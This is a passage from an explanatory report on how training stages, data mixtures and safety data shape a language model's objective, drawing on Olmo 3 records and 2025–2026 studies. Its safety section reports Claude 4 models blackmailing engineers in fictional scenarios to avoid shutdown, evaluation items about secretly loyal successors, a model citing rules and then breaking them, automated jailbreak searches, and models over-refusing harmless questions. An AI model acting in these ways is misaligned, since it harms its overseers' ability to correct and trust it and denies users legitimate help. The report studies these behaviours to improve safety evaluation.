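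Doubling the mathematics loss improved both scores over plain mixing. Both scores also exceeded the best reached at any point in the two staged runs, which were 31.85 on MMLU and 37.91 on GSM8K. The GSM8K gain of 10.92 points is far larger than the sampling error from 1,319 problems. The MMLU gain of 0.87 points is much less certain, since each score has a standard error of about 0.4 points and Li and colleagues ran each recipe only once.

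They repeated the comparison with two other optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes. Training on mathematics first always left the GSM8K score below 1%, and doubling the mathematics loss always improved both scores over plain mixing. But whether putting mathematics last gave a higher GSM8K score than mixing depended on the optimizer. The score was higher with Muon, the optimizer in the table, but lower with AdamW (18.35 against 21.91) and much lower with a new optimizer called ActGD (11.45 against 28.58).

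The learning rate complicates the comparison of data orders. It rose for the first 20,000 of 57,220 steps and then declined, and the mathematics tokens filled only about 7,150 steps. Placing mathematics first put all of those steps in the warm-up, while placing it last put them near the end, when updates were small. Reversing the order therefore also changed how strongly the model learned from each source. Developers usually vary the learning rate in this way, so the effect is real, but it does not come from order alone.

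### Whether loss weights can replace data

Li and colleagues also varied both weights. With the 7-to-1 mixture, GSM8K scores rose from 27.67 at a mathematics loss weight of 1 to 38.59 at 2, 42.46 at 3, 43.29 at 4 and 48.98 at 7. MMLU peaked at a weight of 2 and had fallen to 31.19 at 7.

Three of Li and colleagues' runs have almost the same coefficients, so comparing them can show what exposure adds. The calculation has to use only the tokens that enter the loss. Li and colleagues excluded the problem statements and the first 100 predictions after each document boundary, so mathematics was 12.5% of the tokens in the 7-to-1 mixture but only 9.93% of the tokens in the loss.

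| Knowledge to mathematics | Mathematics tokens | Mathematics loss weight | Mathematics coefficient | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 1 | 3.75 billion | 7 | 43.6% | 31.19 | 48.98 |
| 3 to 1 | 7.5 billion | 3 | 43.6% | 31.75 | 56.71 |
| 1 to 1 | 15 billion | 1 | 43.6% | 31.67 | 59.89 |

The run with four times as much mathematics scored 10.91 points higher on GSM8K and no lower on MMLU, whereas the rows would have matching scores if only the coefficient mattered. Part of the gap may come from timing, because the loss weights took effect only after the warm-up, so the mathematics coefficient in the first two rows was much lower for the first third of training.

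Loss weights thus seem most useful when the developer cannot get more data. The unweighted 3-to-1 mixture scored 32.16 on MMLU and 43.67 on GSM8K, better on both than the 7-to-1 mixture with a mathematics weight of 3 or 4, but it needed twice as many mathematics tokens. Doubling the mathematics loss in the 3-to-1 mixture raised GSM8K further, to 51.40, and barely changed MMLU, at 32.20.

Li and colleagues prove that remixing cannot match or beat the reweighted result on every source at once. Their proof covers two linear regression problems that use separate parts of one model, so learning one never affects the other. Reweighting keeps the mixture fixed and gives each source its own best learning rate, which for plain gradient descent is the same as giving it a loss weight. Remixing changes each source's share of the mixture but uses one learning rate for both.

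If the learning rate is the best one for a source's share, the source's expected final loss always falls as that share rises, because more examples mean less noise. Any other mixture must give at least one source a smaller share, and that source then ends with a higher expected loss than under reweighting, whatever learning rate the developer chooses.

This result is narrower than the name suggests. It allows a new mixture to improve performance on one source at the expense of the other, and it does not cover sources that help or hinder each other, as text sources in a language model do. In the regression problem, one setting of the weights fits both sources perfectly, so every positive choice of coefficients has the same optimum. Reweighting helps there by making learning faster and less noisy. Some of the gain in the language model may have the same cause.

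Li and colleagues developed LARE to avoid searching for loss weights. It sets each weight in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\ell_i}$, where $\ell_i$ is a running average of the loss on source $i$. This changes the objective because the gradient of $2\sqrt{L_i}$ is $\nabla L_i/\sqrt{L_i}$. Apart from the lag in the running average, training moves towards a lower value of $\sum_i m_i\sqrt{L_i}$ instead of $\sum_i m_i L_i$, where $m_i$ is source $i$'s share of the tokens in the loss. In a run on 240 billion tokens of knowledge, mathematics and code, LARE raised the GSM8K score from 29.72 to 46.78 and the MMLU score from 34.13 to 34.96.

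A developer cannot choose a weight for other settings from results on one pair of sources and one small model. Even in this setting, doubling the mathematics loss raised GSM8K scores by 5.6 to 10.9 points, depending on the optimizer. But the results do refute the idea that the loss formula and the token totals determine the outcome, since one counterexample is enough.

### When the specialised data arrives

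Midtraining changes the data mixture partway through training, so the developer has to choose when to introduce the new data as well as its share of the mixture. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026) varied both. They pretrained models of 70 and 160 million parameters on 128 billion tokens, mostly web text. They introduced code at points between 12 and 105 billion tokens into training, at 10% to 80% of the mixture, and measured the loss on code.

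The best share of code depended on when the code was introduced. With an early start, 80% gave the lowest loss, but with a start at 105 billion tokens it did substantially worse than 10%. A larger share also didn't make up for a later start. Loss was higher with 20% code starting at 63 billion tokens than with 10% starting at 42 billion, and higher still with 30% starting at 84 billion. If each run continued to 128 billion tokens, the 10%, 20% and 30% runs included about 8.6, 13.0 and 13.2 billion tokens of code, so the later runs did worse despite having more code.

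A related comparison used five random seeds for fine-tuning. The 160-million-parameter model had a loss of 2.134 on Python code when code made up 20% of its training data from 12.6 billion tokens onwards. The loss was 2.219 when training switched entirely to code at 83 billion tokens, even though this supplied roughly twice as much code. The late switch also left the model worse at predicting ordinary web text after fine-tuning, with a loss of 5.369 compared with 5.079.

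Liu and colleagues suggest that a model loses plasticity, the ability to adapt to a new kind of data, as pretraining goes on. The falling learning rate could also explain why the model learns little from code introduced late, but it less easily explains why 80% code is worse than 10%. Under either explanation, late specialisation can still work, since the larger model in the Muon run learned mathematics well from a late stage that contained only mathematics. A reviewer needs to know both the midtraining share and when midtraining began.

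### Why mixtures chosen in small runs can fail

Developers cannot afford to try many mixtures at full scale, so they often test them in short runs and use the best one for the long run. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, show why this can go wrong when good data is scarce. If a source contains $n$ tokens and has share $h$ in a run of $T$ tokens, the model sees each of its tokens

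$$\frac{T h}{n}$$

times on average. A longer run with the same mixture repeats the source more often, and the benefit of further repetitions shrinks.

One study mixed WikiText, a set of good Wikipedia articles with about 117 million tokens, with a web crawl large enough never to repeat. For a model of 1.17 billion parameters trained on 3.74 billion tokens, the best mixture was 15% WikiText, which repeats it about five times. In a trial with one sixteenth of the tokens, the best mixture was 100% WikiText. That mixture repeated WikiText twice in the trial but would have repeated it 32 times in the full run.

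They fix this by shrinking the source along with the run. A trial with one sixteenth of the tokens uses one sixteenth of WikiText, so any share produces the same number of repetitions as in the full run. This reduced the error in the predicted share from 0.85 to 0.10. With PubMed, a collection of biomedical abstracts, the error fell from 0.70 to 0.15.

The method failed for a model of 30 million parameters, where the error rose from 0.25 to 0.55. The best mixture for that model repeated WikiText about 24 times, and the shrunken version of WikiText contained too little distinct text to learn from. Another solution is to run uncontrolled trials at several lengths and fit a straight line through their best mixtures. For the largest model on WikiText, a line through two such trials had an error of 0.09, about the same as one controlled trial, but the two trials used 19% of the full token budget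 instead of 6%.

These experiments are small by current standards, and Zhou and colleagues ran most configurations only once. But repetition is calculated the same way at any scale. A developer who cites small trials to support a mixture should be able to say how often each scarce source repeated in the trials and in the final run.

### Prompt shares in reinforcement learning

In RL, the same formula applies to rewards. If a share $z_k$ of the prompts comes from task $k$, and $J_k$ is the expected reward on that task, including any KL penalty, training aims to maximise

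$$\sum_k z_k J_k(\theta)$$

Doubling the share of safety prompts therefore doubles the coefficient on the safety reward relative to the others, even though the grader and its scores stay the same.

A prompt's weight depends on the algorithm as well as the share, as the slopes of $h$ showed. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes giving more weight to prompts that the model rarely solves. Tasks also differ in the size of their gradients. In the experiments of *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (2025), code and financial questions had the largest gradients and competition mathematics the smallest, so equal shares did not give tasks equal influence on the updates. However, gradient size was a poor predictor of how much the model would gain from a task.

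GRPO gets no gradient from a prompt whose responses all receive the same reward, and the proportion of such prompts also varies from task to task. Suppose two tasks each supply half the prompts, but 80% of the first task's prompts and 20% of the second's give no gradient. Then only a fifth of the prompts that do give a gradient come from the first task. In *Multi-Task GRPO*, Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) regard this as a distortion of the intended weights. Their sampler filters out the prompts that give no gradient and draws new ones until the remaining prompts match the target shares.

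Matching the shares after filtering changes the objective instead of restoring it. The average in the formula includes prompts that give no gradient, so an ordinary batch already follows the weighted sum. If a fraction $\rho_k$ of a task's prompts give no gradient, matching the shares after filtering multiplies that task's coefficient by $1/(1-\rho_k)$. In the example, the multipliers are 5 and 1.25. The developer may well want this, but the multipliers change as the model learns and do not appear in a list of prompt shares.

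Ramesh and colleagues also adjust the target shares during training. In the strictest version, the shares always move towards the task with the lowest reward, so the objective becomes the reward on the worst task instead of the average. That made the shares swing from one task to another, so the final method also takes recent improvement into account. On nine puzzle tasks with a 3-billion-parameter model, the final method raised accuracy on the worst task by 16 percentage points over GRPO with equal shares. Average accuracy fell as they put more emphasis on the worst task. Training on the three puzzle families one after another reached at most 41.1% on the worst task, compared with 46.3% for their method, and the result depended on the order.

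### The objection that a mixture is only data

The training objective includes the data mixture as well as the loss function, because the objective is an expected loss and an expectation needs a distribution. Changing a source's share from $m_i$ to $m_i'$ has the same effect on the weighted sum as keeping the share and multiplying that source's loss by $m_i'/m_i$. A reviewer who counts the multiplier as part of the objective therefore has the same reason to count the share.

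The objection is right that a source's share of the data mixture does more than set a coefficient, as the effects of exposure and repetition show. The share is also weak evidence of what the developer values. A source may have a small share because it is tiny, or a large one because it is hard to learn.

The developer's reasons for choosing the mixture are better evidence. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes the choice as a second optimisation around the first, in which the developer trains a model on each candidate mixture and picks the mixture whose model has the lowest loss on a validation set. The contents of that set therefore influence the training objective even though the model never trains on them. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, left web text out of their validation sets to get a clearer signal, so the mixture with 15% WikiText is best for predicting WikiText. A developer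 who also wanted the model to predict web text well would probably have chosen a different share.

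## Where safety training enters and what survives of it

Safety data, like mathematics or code, makes up a share of the training mixture and is added at a particular point in training. Developers can add it at almost any stage, and later stages usually train the model for other purposes. A reviewer therefore needs to know which stage a model's safety behaviour comes from and how much of that behaviour remains after later training. Some experiments on this measure how often a model helps with harmful requests, while others measure how often it would deceive people or resist being shut down. Training can change one of these without changing the other.

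### The forms that safety training takes

The simplest safety intervention in pretraining is filtering, which removes harmful documents. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) studies three ways to keep some of the information instead. Developers can rewrite a harmful passage so that it keeps its facts but explains why acting on them would be dangerous. They can turn the most harmful passages into dialogues in which one speaker asks for help and the other refuses. They can also insert a tag at random points in harmful text, so that the model learns to predict the tag there. When the model responds, a search procedure called SafeBeam follows ten candidate continuations at once and discards the half after which the tag is most probable.

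For SFT and preference optimization, developers supply safe example responses and comparisons, as in the earlier medicine example. The effect of the same SFT examples can vary greatly between models. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) fine-tuned two models on one safety dataset. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average safety score rose by 0.39 for a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and by 0.02 for IBM's Granite. They suspect that the examples suited the distilled model better because DeepSeek-R1 had written them.

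In RL, safety enters through the reward. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, use a judge model that grades how far a response helps with a harmful request, from 1 for a refusal to 5 for complete help. It grades the final answer and the visible reasoning separately, and the reward is

$$r = 0.75\,\frac{5-g_{\text{answer}}}{4} + 0.25\,\frac{5-g_{\text{reasoning}}}{4}$$

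A response that works out a complete harmful plan and then refuses still earns 0.75. For harmless requests, the reward measures helpfulness, so a model cannot score well by refusing everything.

A safety reward in the training record does not guarantee a safer model. Latif and colleagues trained a small reasoning model, VibeThinker-3B, on such a reward with GRPO, adding a safety instruction to every prompt during training. When they tested it without the instruction, 15.2% of its responses to harmful requests were unsafe, compared with 15.4% before training.

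### Safety text in pretraining

The main evidence on pretraining comes from *Alignment Pretraining* by Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026). They pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, and varied only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary text, and another on text from which a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI. For two more, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems acted well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

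The evaluation used 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, and the other 1,503 tested whether any effect generalised. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

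| Pretraining text | Questions covered by the documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, but it lowered average post-training scores on seven capability benchmarks by 2 to 4 points.

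Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same SFT and DPO stages. With a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model that had seen the aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. The gap narrowed from 36 points to 25.

If post-training had tilted both models with the same rewards, the difference between their log-odds would have stayed the same, whereas exact imitation would have reduced it to zero. Calculated from the average rates, the difference fell from about 2.1 to about 1.7 during post-training, which is much closer to the result of a tilt. This comparison is approximate because the rates are averages over many questions and the prompts differed.

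The effect of the misaligned documents, by contrast, reversed after post-training. The model that had seen them then made fewer misaligned choices than the model pretrained on ordinary text. One possible explanation is that a model is easier to train away from bad behaviour if it has learned to represent that behaviour clearly. A reviewer therefore cannot assume that later training will preserve even the direction of an early influence.

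Adding the aligned documents late worked nearly as well as adding them early. When Tice and colleagues added them only in an extra billion tokens at the end of base training, the post-trained model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents ran throughout. Running them throughout took about eleven times as many synthetic tokens. In the midtraining experiments with code, however, later starts gave worse results even with more code.

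The results have two main limitations. The evaluation asked for a choice between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well over a long task. The post-training was also a weak test of persistence, because its safety data mostly covered misuse and toxic content rather than deception or power-seeking, and it included no RLVR.

### When to start

Sam and colleagues pretrained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They used only text judged safe until they introduced the rewritten passages, refusals and tags, which they did at the start, after 20% or 60% of the tokens, or never.

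The best time to introduce the safety data depended on how the model generated its responses. With ordinary sampling from the ten most likely tokens, base models were safest when the safety data started 20% or 60% of the way through training, and least safe when they had seen only safe text. The pattern after instruction tuning was similar. With SafeBeam, starting immediately was best. Sam and colleagues suggest that longer training helps the model associate the tag with harmful text more reliably, which SafeBeam depends on.

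The differences were clearest after one pass of fine-tuning on the math problems in GSM8K, which are harmless but can weaken refusals. After that pass, the model with the 20% start was safest with ordinary sampling, while an immediate start remained best with SafeBeam. But when an attacker searched for strings of text that would make each model comply, SafeBeam worked better with the delayed starts. A reviewer who reads that safety data entered "early" therefore also needs to know the decoding method and the kind of attack the developer had in mind.

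An earlier start also gave the model more safety data in total. Sam and colleagues reply that safety did not rise steadily with the amount, so timing must matter too. Their results show that more safety data does not always make a model safer, but an intermediate amount could be best regardless of when it is introduced. Separating the effects of timing and amount would require runs that keep the amount fixed and vary only the starting point.

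### When later data conflicts with earlier safety training

Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to a gap in what safety training covered. Most of that training used ordinary chats, but in the scenarios the model acted on its own with tools, and there it fell back on what pretraining text suggests an AI would do. Training on stories about well-behaved AI and documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic intends the model to have, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

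Kutasov and colleagues found that such improvements survived RL. But RL also improved the baseline model, so it was pushing in the same direction as the documents, and the result does not show what happens when the two conflict.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) created such a conflict in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. Their models assigned ships to trade routes in a fictional world. They midtrained one model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair-trade rules, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. On new cases where the two led to different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples with cases in which profit took priority over the charter reduced this to 13%.

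The 164 examples made up only 2% of the fine-tuning data, but they were the only ones in which the two motives conflicted, and all of them favoured profit. The other 98% fit both motives equally well, so they did not train the model to prefer either. The 2% figure therefore understates the influence of the 164 examples. A reviewer should find the later examples in which safety conflicts with another aim and check what share of them favour safety.

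In conversation, the two fine-tuned models were hard to tell apart. Both described the charter correctly and endorsed it at about the same rate, but one usually did not follow it when choosing a ship.

The fine-tuning method also mattered. For a Gemma model that answered without visible reasoning, the midtraining documents raised charter-following by 34 points when the next stage was SFT and by only 8 points when it was RL, both with ambiguous examples. With visible reasoning, RL reduced the benefit only slightly, but the model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning and then chose profit.

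Midtraining did help somewhat with rules that fine-tuning left out. When the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules, the midtraining documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The task was artificial, and Baines and colleagues caution that their methods may differ from those of leading developers.

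### Olmo 3 from stage to stage

Most developers release only the final model, but the Allen Institute for AI also released intermediate checkpoints of Olmo 3. Training splits after the base model into two branches, one leading to an ordinary instruction-following model and the other to a reasoning model. Latif and colleagues tested twelve of the 7-billion-parameter checkpoints on 436 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 prompts from AILuminate, another safety benchmark. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each final answer was unsafe.

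| Checkpoint | Unsafe on SORRY-Bench | Unsafe on AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% |
| Instruct, after RL | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| Think, after RL | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Nearly all of the improvement appears at the SFT checkpoint. The unsafe rate rises after DPO in both branches, and RL brings it back down on SORRY-Bench.

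The SORRY-Bench figures for the Instruct branch correspond to 13, 23 and 17 unsafe answers, so the differences among them could be largely noise. AILuminate gives stronger evidence of erosion, because the number of unsafe answers roughly doubles between SFT and the end of RL, from about 58 to about 118. With SORRY-Bench's own stricter judge, the unsafe rate also rises over the same stages, from 14.2% to 24.1%. A reviewer who saw only the fall from 39.0% to 3.9% would miss these increases.

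Released checkpoints can show when a rate changed but not why. Between SFT and DPO, the data and the loss both changed, and the model received more training. Finding out which of these raised the unsafe rate would take several runs from the same SFT checkpoint, each changing one thing. The rate can rise even when the DPO data includes safety examples. Tice and colleagues used a DPO set that follows the Olmo 3 recipe, and nearly 10% of its pairs concerned safety.

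The gap between the branches is just as hard to explain. Latif and colleagues point out that the branches differ in data as well as objectives. The tests also allowed the reasoning models 12,000 tokens per response and the Instruct models 1,024. Reasoning before answering may also contribute. Users can switch reasoning on or off in Qwen3 models without changing the weights. Switching it on raised the unsafe rate at all four sizes tested, by 1.7 to 9.1 points, although the smallest increase could be due to chance.

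The remaining five checkpoints, called RL-Zero, were trained with RL directly from the base model. Their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench were 10.3% for the one trained on instruction following, 20.2% for a mixture of tasks, 25.7% for code, 35.1% for mathematics and 55.7% for general tasks. The prompts and rewards changed together, so this comparison cannot isolate a cause either. But the wide range shows that knowing a stage used RL is not enough to predict its effect on safety.

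### Whether RLVR preserves safety

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, argue that RLVR can improve reasoning without harming safety. Their proof divides the possible responses to a prompt into paths. Each path $r$ has a fixed probability $g(r)$ of being correct and a fixed probability $s(r)$ of being safe. They assume that training reaches the tilted optimum, in which each path has the factor $w(r) = e^{g(r)/\beta}$. The average safety then changes by

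$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]}$$

where the covariance measures whether safe paths tend to be the ones that training favours. If safety and correctness are independent among the reference model's paths, the covariance is zero and safety does not change.

If they are not independent, Cho and colleagues bound the change by the square root of the chi-squared divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions. This bound is often too loose to be useful. If the reference model solves a problem half the time and the optimum solves it almost always, the bound is about 1, which would allow safety to fall from 100% to zero.

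The larger difficulty is that the proof, like the sum of tilts, treats each prompt separately. RLVR trains on problems with checkable answers, which do not include the harmful requests a safety reviewer mostly cares about. The proof therefore does not cover how training on mathematics changes the model's responses to those requests.

Their experiments compared fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with the models they started from. The rate of harmful answers fell by about 3 percentage points on average after RLVR and rose by about 25 after SFT. But on the largest test set, which has 1,000 harmful prompts, four of the six RLVR models gave harmful answers more often than before. The RLVR average fell because of two models that started from a mathematics model with a harmful rate of 62.6%, which left plenty of room for improvement.

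The 32-billion-parameter models allow a closer comparison because they all started from the same checkpoint and were trained on mathematics. On that test set, the starting model gave harmful answers 9.9% of the time. The rate rose to 15.7% after RLVR, and to 27.5% and 50.3% in two SFT models. RLVR therefore made the model less safe, but much less so than SFT did. The training data also differed, so the training method may not account for the whole difference.

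Other measures of safety show more erosion. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy et al., 2026) compares released reasoning models with instruction-tuned baselines. On prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, average toxicity was 17.7% for the baselines, 31.4% for models trained with GRPO or similar methods, and 41.9% for SFT models. Stereotyping increased most in the GRPO group. These are again comparisons of released models, but they suggest that testing only harmful requests may be too narrow. The SFT models also refused 82.7% of harmless questions about ethics, compared with 0.5% for the baselines, so a higher refusal rate does not necessarily mean a model is safer.

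*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) isolates one cause of erosion, though in SFT, by comparing training on mathematics problems and solutions with and without long reasoning traces. Training with the traces made three models much more likely to comply with harmful requests, while training without them did far less damage. After training with the traces, 67.3% of responses to harmful requests contained reasoning that led the model to help, compared with 31.0% without the traces and 6.3% before training. A dataset with no harmful content can therefore weaken refusals through the style of reasoning it teaches.

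### What the position of safety data tells a reviewer

If safety data appears only in pretraining or midtraining, its effect may survive, especially where later stages don't address the same choices. The reviewer then looks for later examples or rewards that favour a different choice, and even a few should cause concern. If safety data appears late, fewer later stages could undo it, but it may cover only some of the situations in which people will use the model. Anthropic's chat-based safety training, for example, came late in the pipeline and did not cover tool use.

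If the last training stage included no safety data, there is reason to test the model again, though its safety may not have declined. The test should use the same harmful and harmless requests before and after that stage, with the same format and decoding settings. It should also include situations in which the safe action reduces the model's reward or prevents it from finishing a task, because the model may answer questions about its values the same way even after its behaviour has changed. If the rate of unsafe actions rises, the reviewer can reject a claim that the stage preserved safety, even without knowing which part of the stage caused the rise. The developer needs to know the cause to fix the problem, and finding it requires new training runs from the earlier checkpoint.

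## Reconstructing the objective from training records

A reviewer who can see a developer's training records can reconstruct much of the combined objective, but this takes a good deal more than copying out the loss formulas. The work has six steps:

1. List the stages and branches, with the checkpoint from which each one starts.
2. For each stage, record the loss, averaging rule, data shares, reward sources, reference model, KL coefficient, learning rate and stopping rule.
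3. Rewrite each stage as imitation or as a tilt.
4. Measure how far each stage moved the policy.
5. Rerun small versions of the training with one stage removed, moved or reweighted.
6. Write down the combined objective and list what it leaves out.

Two open model families show how this works in practice. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the branches, data and selection decisions behind the Olmo 3 family. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) gives exact settings for OLMo 2 1B, an older and smaller model from the same developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues re-ran Ai2's official recipe, starting from the end of pretraining, to test whether one can tell which documents a model was trained on.

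### Stages and branches

Olmo 3 comes in two sizes, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Its training follows four paths:

| Path | Starts from | Stages |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Untrained weights | Pretraining, midtraining, long-context extension |
| Think | Base | SFT, DPO, RL |
| Instruct | Think, after SFT | SFT, DPO, RL |
| RL-Zero | Base | RL only |

Long-context extension continues training on longer documents, so that the model can handle about 65,000 tokens at once instead of 8,000.

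Ettinger and colleagues started Instruct training from the Think model after SFT, because this raised the average score of an intermediate 7-billion-parameter version from 44.5 to 47.8. Instruct therefore went through two SFT stages, which is easy to overlook. Latif and colleagues measured a fall in unsafe answers between the base model and Instruct SFT, but most of it had already happened by the end of the first stage, Think SFT.

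Adding up the tokens is a simple check on the list. The 7-billion-parameter base model saw 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, 100 billion in midtraining and 50 billion in long-context extension, which is close to the reported total of about 6.05 trillion. For the larger model, Ettinger and colleagues stopped pretraining at 5.5 trillion tokens, ran midtraining twice on 100 billion and extended the context on another 100 billion. Those stages add up to 5.8 trillion, but their results table lists 6.2 trillion. The 400-billion-token difference is four times the size of a midtraining run, so a reviewer should ask the developer about it.

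Stage names can also mislead, because midtraining in Olmo 3 already contains much of what people associate with post-training. Its mixture includes 8.3 billion tokens of reasoning traces and 6.1 billion of instructions with responses, together about 14% of the total. Two thirds of the long-context data comes from the same mixture. If the sampling was proportional, that adds nearly 5 billion more reasoning and instruction tokens for the smaller model. The RL-Zero models, which were trained with RL "directly" from the base model, therefore started from a model that had already seen roughly 19 billion such tokens.

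Some of the instruction data comes from the SFT set of Tülu 3, an earlier Ai2 recipe that included safety prompts. The base model had probably seen some refusals, so a reviewer can't use it as a clean baseline for safety training.

Ettinger and colleagues tested an intermediate mixture with and without the reasoning and instruction data, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Including the data raised the base model's average score from 48.8 to 50.7 and its mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7. A reviewer would therefore be wrong to attribute all of the final model's reasoning ability to post-training.

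### Settings for each stage

Banaei and colleagues used these settings for OLMo 2 1B:

| Stage | Objective | Data | Learning rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midtraining | Next-token loss | 50 billion tokens | 0.000074, falling to 0 | 23,852 updates |
| SFT | Next-token loss on responses | 861,812 examples | 0.00003, falling to 0 | 2 passes |
| DPO | Length-normalised, β = 5 | 371,767 pairs | 0.0000025, falling to 0 | 1 pass |
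| First RLVR stage | Group-normalised advantages, KL coefficient 0.01 | 29,689 mathematics and instruction-following prompts | 0.0000005, constant | 2,604 steps |
| Second RLVR stage | Same | 7,499 mathematics prompts | 0.0000005, constant | 2,604 steps |

Each stage starts from the model the previous one produced. In both RLVR stages, the KL penalty also measures distance from a frozen copy of that starting model, so the condition for adding up tilts holds. Each RLVR step uses 48 prompts with 16 responses each. At that rate, the full second stage goes through its prompts almost 17 times, but Ai2 released the checkpoint from step 2,000, after about 13 passes.

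The learning rate belongs in the record because it affects how much each piece of data counts. Banaei and colleagues inserted new documents at different points in midtraining and measured how much more probable each one became. For documents inserted during the first 4,000 updates, the gain in log-probability peaked at 0.084 per token, and 21% of it remained at the end of the stage. For documents inserted after update 20,000, the gain peaked at only 0.022 because the learning rate had fallen, but 82% of it remained.

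The two groups ended with almost the same gain, about 0.018, because the falling learning rate happened to cancel the effect of forgetting. A reviewer can't assume the same cancellation in a run with a different schedule.

A data share should be reported with its unit, such as examples or tokens. In Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter Think model, safety prompts made up 4.0% of the SFT examples and 5.9% of the preference pairs. For Instruct, the shares were 5.1% and 10.3%. These are shares of examples, so if the loss averages over tokens and the safety responses are shorter than the rest, their weight in the loss is smaller than these percentages.

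The stopping rule can matter as much as anything else on the list. Ettinger and colleagues first released the 32-billion-parameter Think model after 750 steps of RL. Ai2's announcement, *Olmo 3*, describes Olmo 3.1 Think as the same run continued for another 21 days. Between step 750 and step 2,300, the score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1, while the score on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, fell from 74.2 to 69.1. The safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6, although the RL data had no separate safety category. Performance was still improving when limits on computing power ended the run at step 2,300, so the final balance between these abilities depended partly on the compute budget.

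### Where the records and the run disagree

Banaei and colleagues tried to reproduce Ai2's training exactly, which exposed several differences between what Ai2 wrote down and what it ran. The midtraining configuration sets the coefficient of the z-loss, a small stabilising term, to 0.00001. But the training code never passes this coefficient to the loss function, so the function uses its default of 0.0001. For RLVR, the names of Ai2's experiments give learning rates of 0.0000007 and 0.0000009, while the published commands give 0.0000005. The logged configurations that could show which rates Ai2 used are not public.

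Ai2's logged run also summed the SFT loss over response tokens, whereas Banaei and colleagues used the code's default, which averages it within each small batch of two examples. Averaging gives tokens in short refusals more weight than tokens in long answers, while summing weights them equally. Reconstructing Ai2's objective from the default settings alone would therefore give the wrong token weights.

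Even a complete list of the training documents can include text the model did not learn from. OLMo's code ignores the loss on any stretch of text in which a short sequence repeats at least 32 times in a row. This rule covered the full text of two documents that Banaei and colleagues inserted, so the model processed them but was not updated on them.

Logs of the actual run are the best evidence, followed by the exact version of the code. Configuration files and papers record what the developer meant to do, so they are useful for judging intentions, but a reviewer should check them before using them in a calculation.

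### Rewriting the stages

Midtraining and SFT both train the model to imitate data, and in practice they stop before the model fits that data exactly. The later stages of OLMo 2 1B are tilts, but their coefficients are misleading at first sight.

In the DPO stage, β = 5 looks like a very strong penalty. Length-normalised DPO, however, divides the log-ratio of each response by its number of tokens, $|y|$. Solving for the policy, as in ordinary DPO, gives

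$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{|y|\,\big(r(y)-c\big)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $c$ is the constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two responses of 500 tokens, β = 5 has the same effect as an ordinary β of 0.01. Length also changes the direction of the tilt. In ordinary DPO, two responses with equal rewards keep their relative odds. With length normalisation, the longer one gains more if their reward is above $c$ and loses more if it is below.

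The RLVR stages multiply the verifier's score by ten, so a correct answer earns 10 and a wrong one 0. This looks like a way to strengthen the reward relative to the KL penalty. But the algorithm then subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. If half the answers are correct, the mean and the standard deviation are both 5, and the advantages are

$$\frac{10-5}{5} = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0-5}{5} = -1$$

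With scores of 1 and 0, the mean and standard deviation would both be 0.5, and the advantages would again be 1 and −1 because the factor of ten cancels.

What remains is a gap of 2 between correct and wrong answers, and a KL coefficient of 0.01. If the advantages were fixed rewards, the optimum would multiply the odds of a correct answer by

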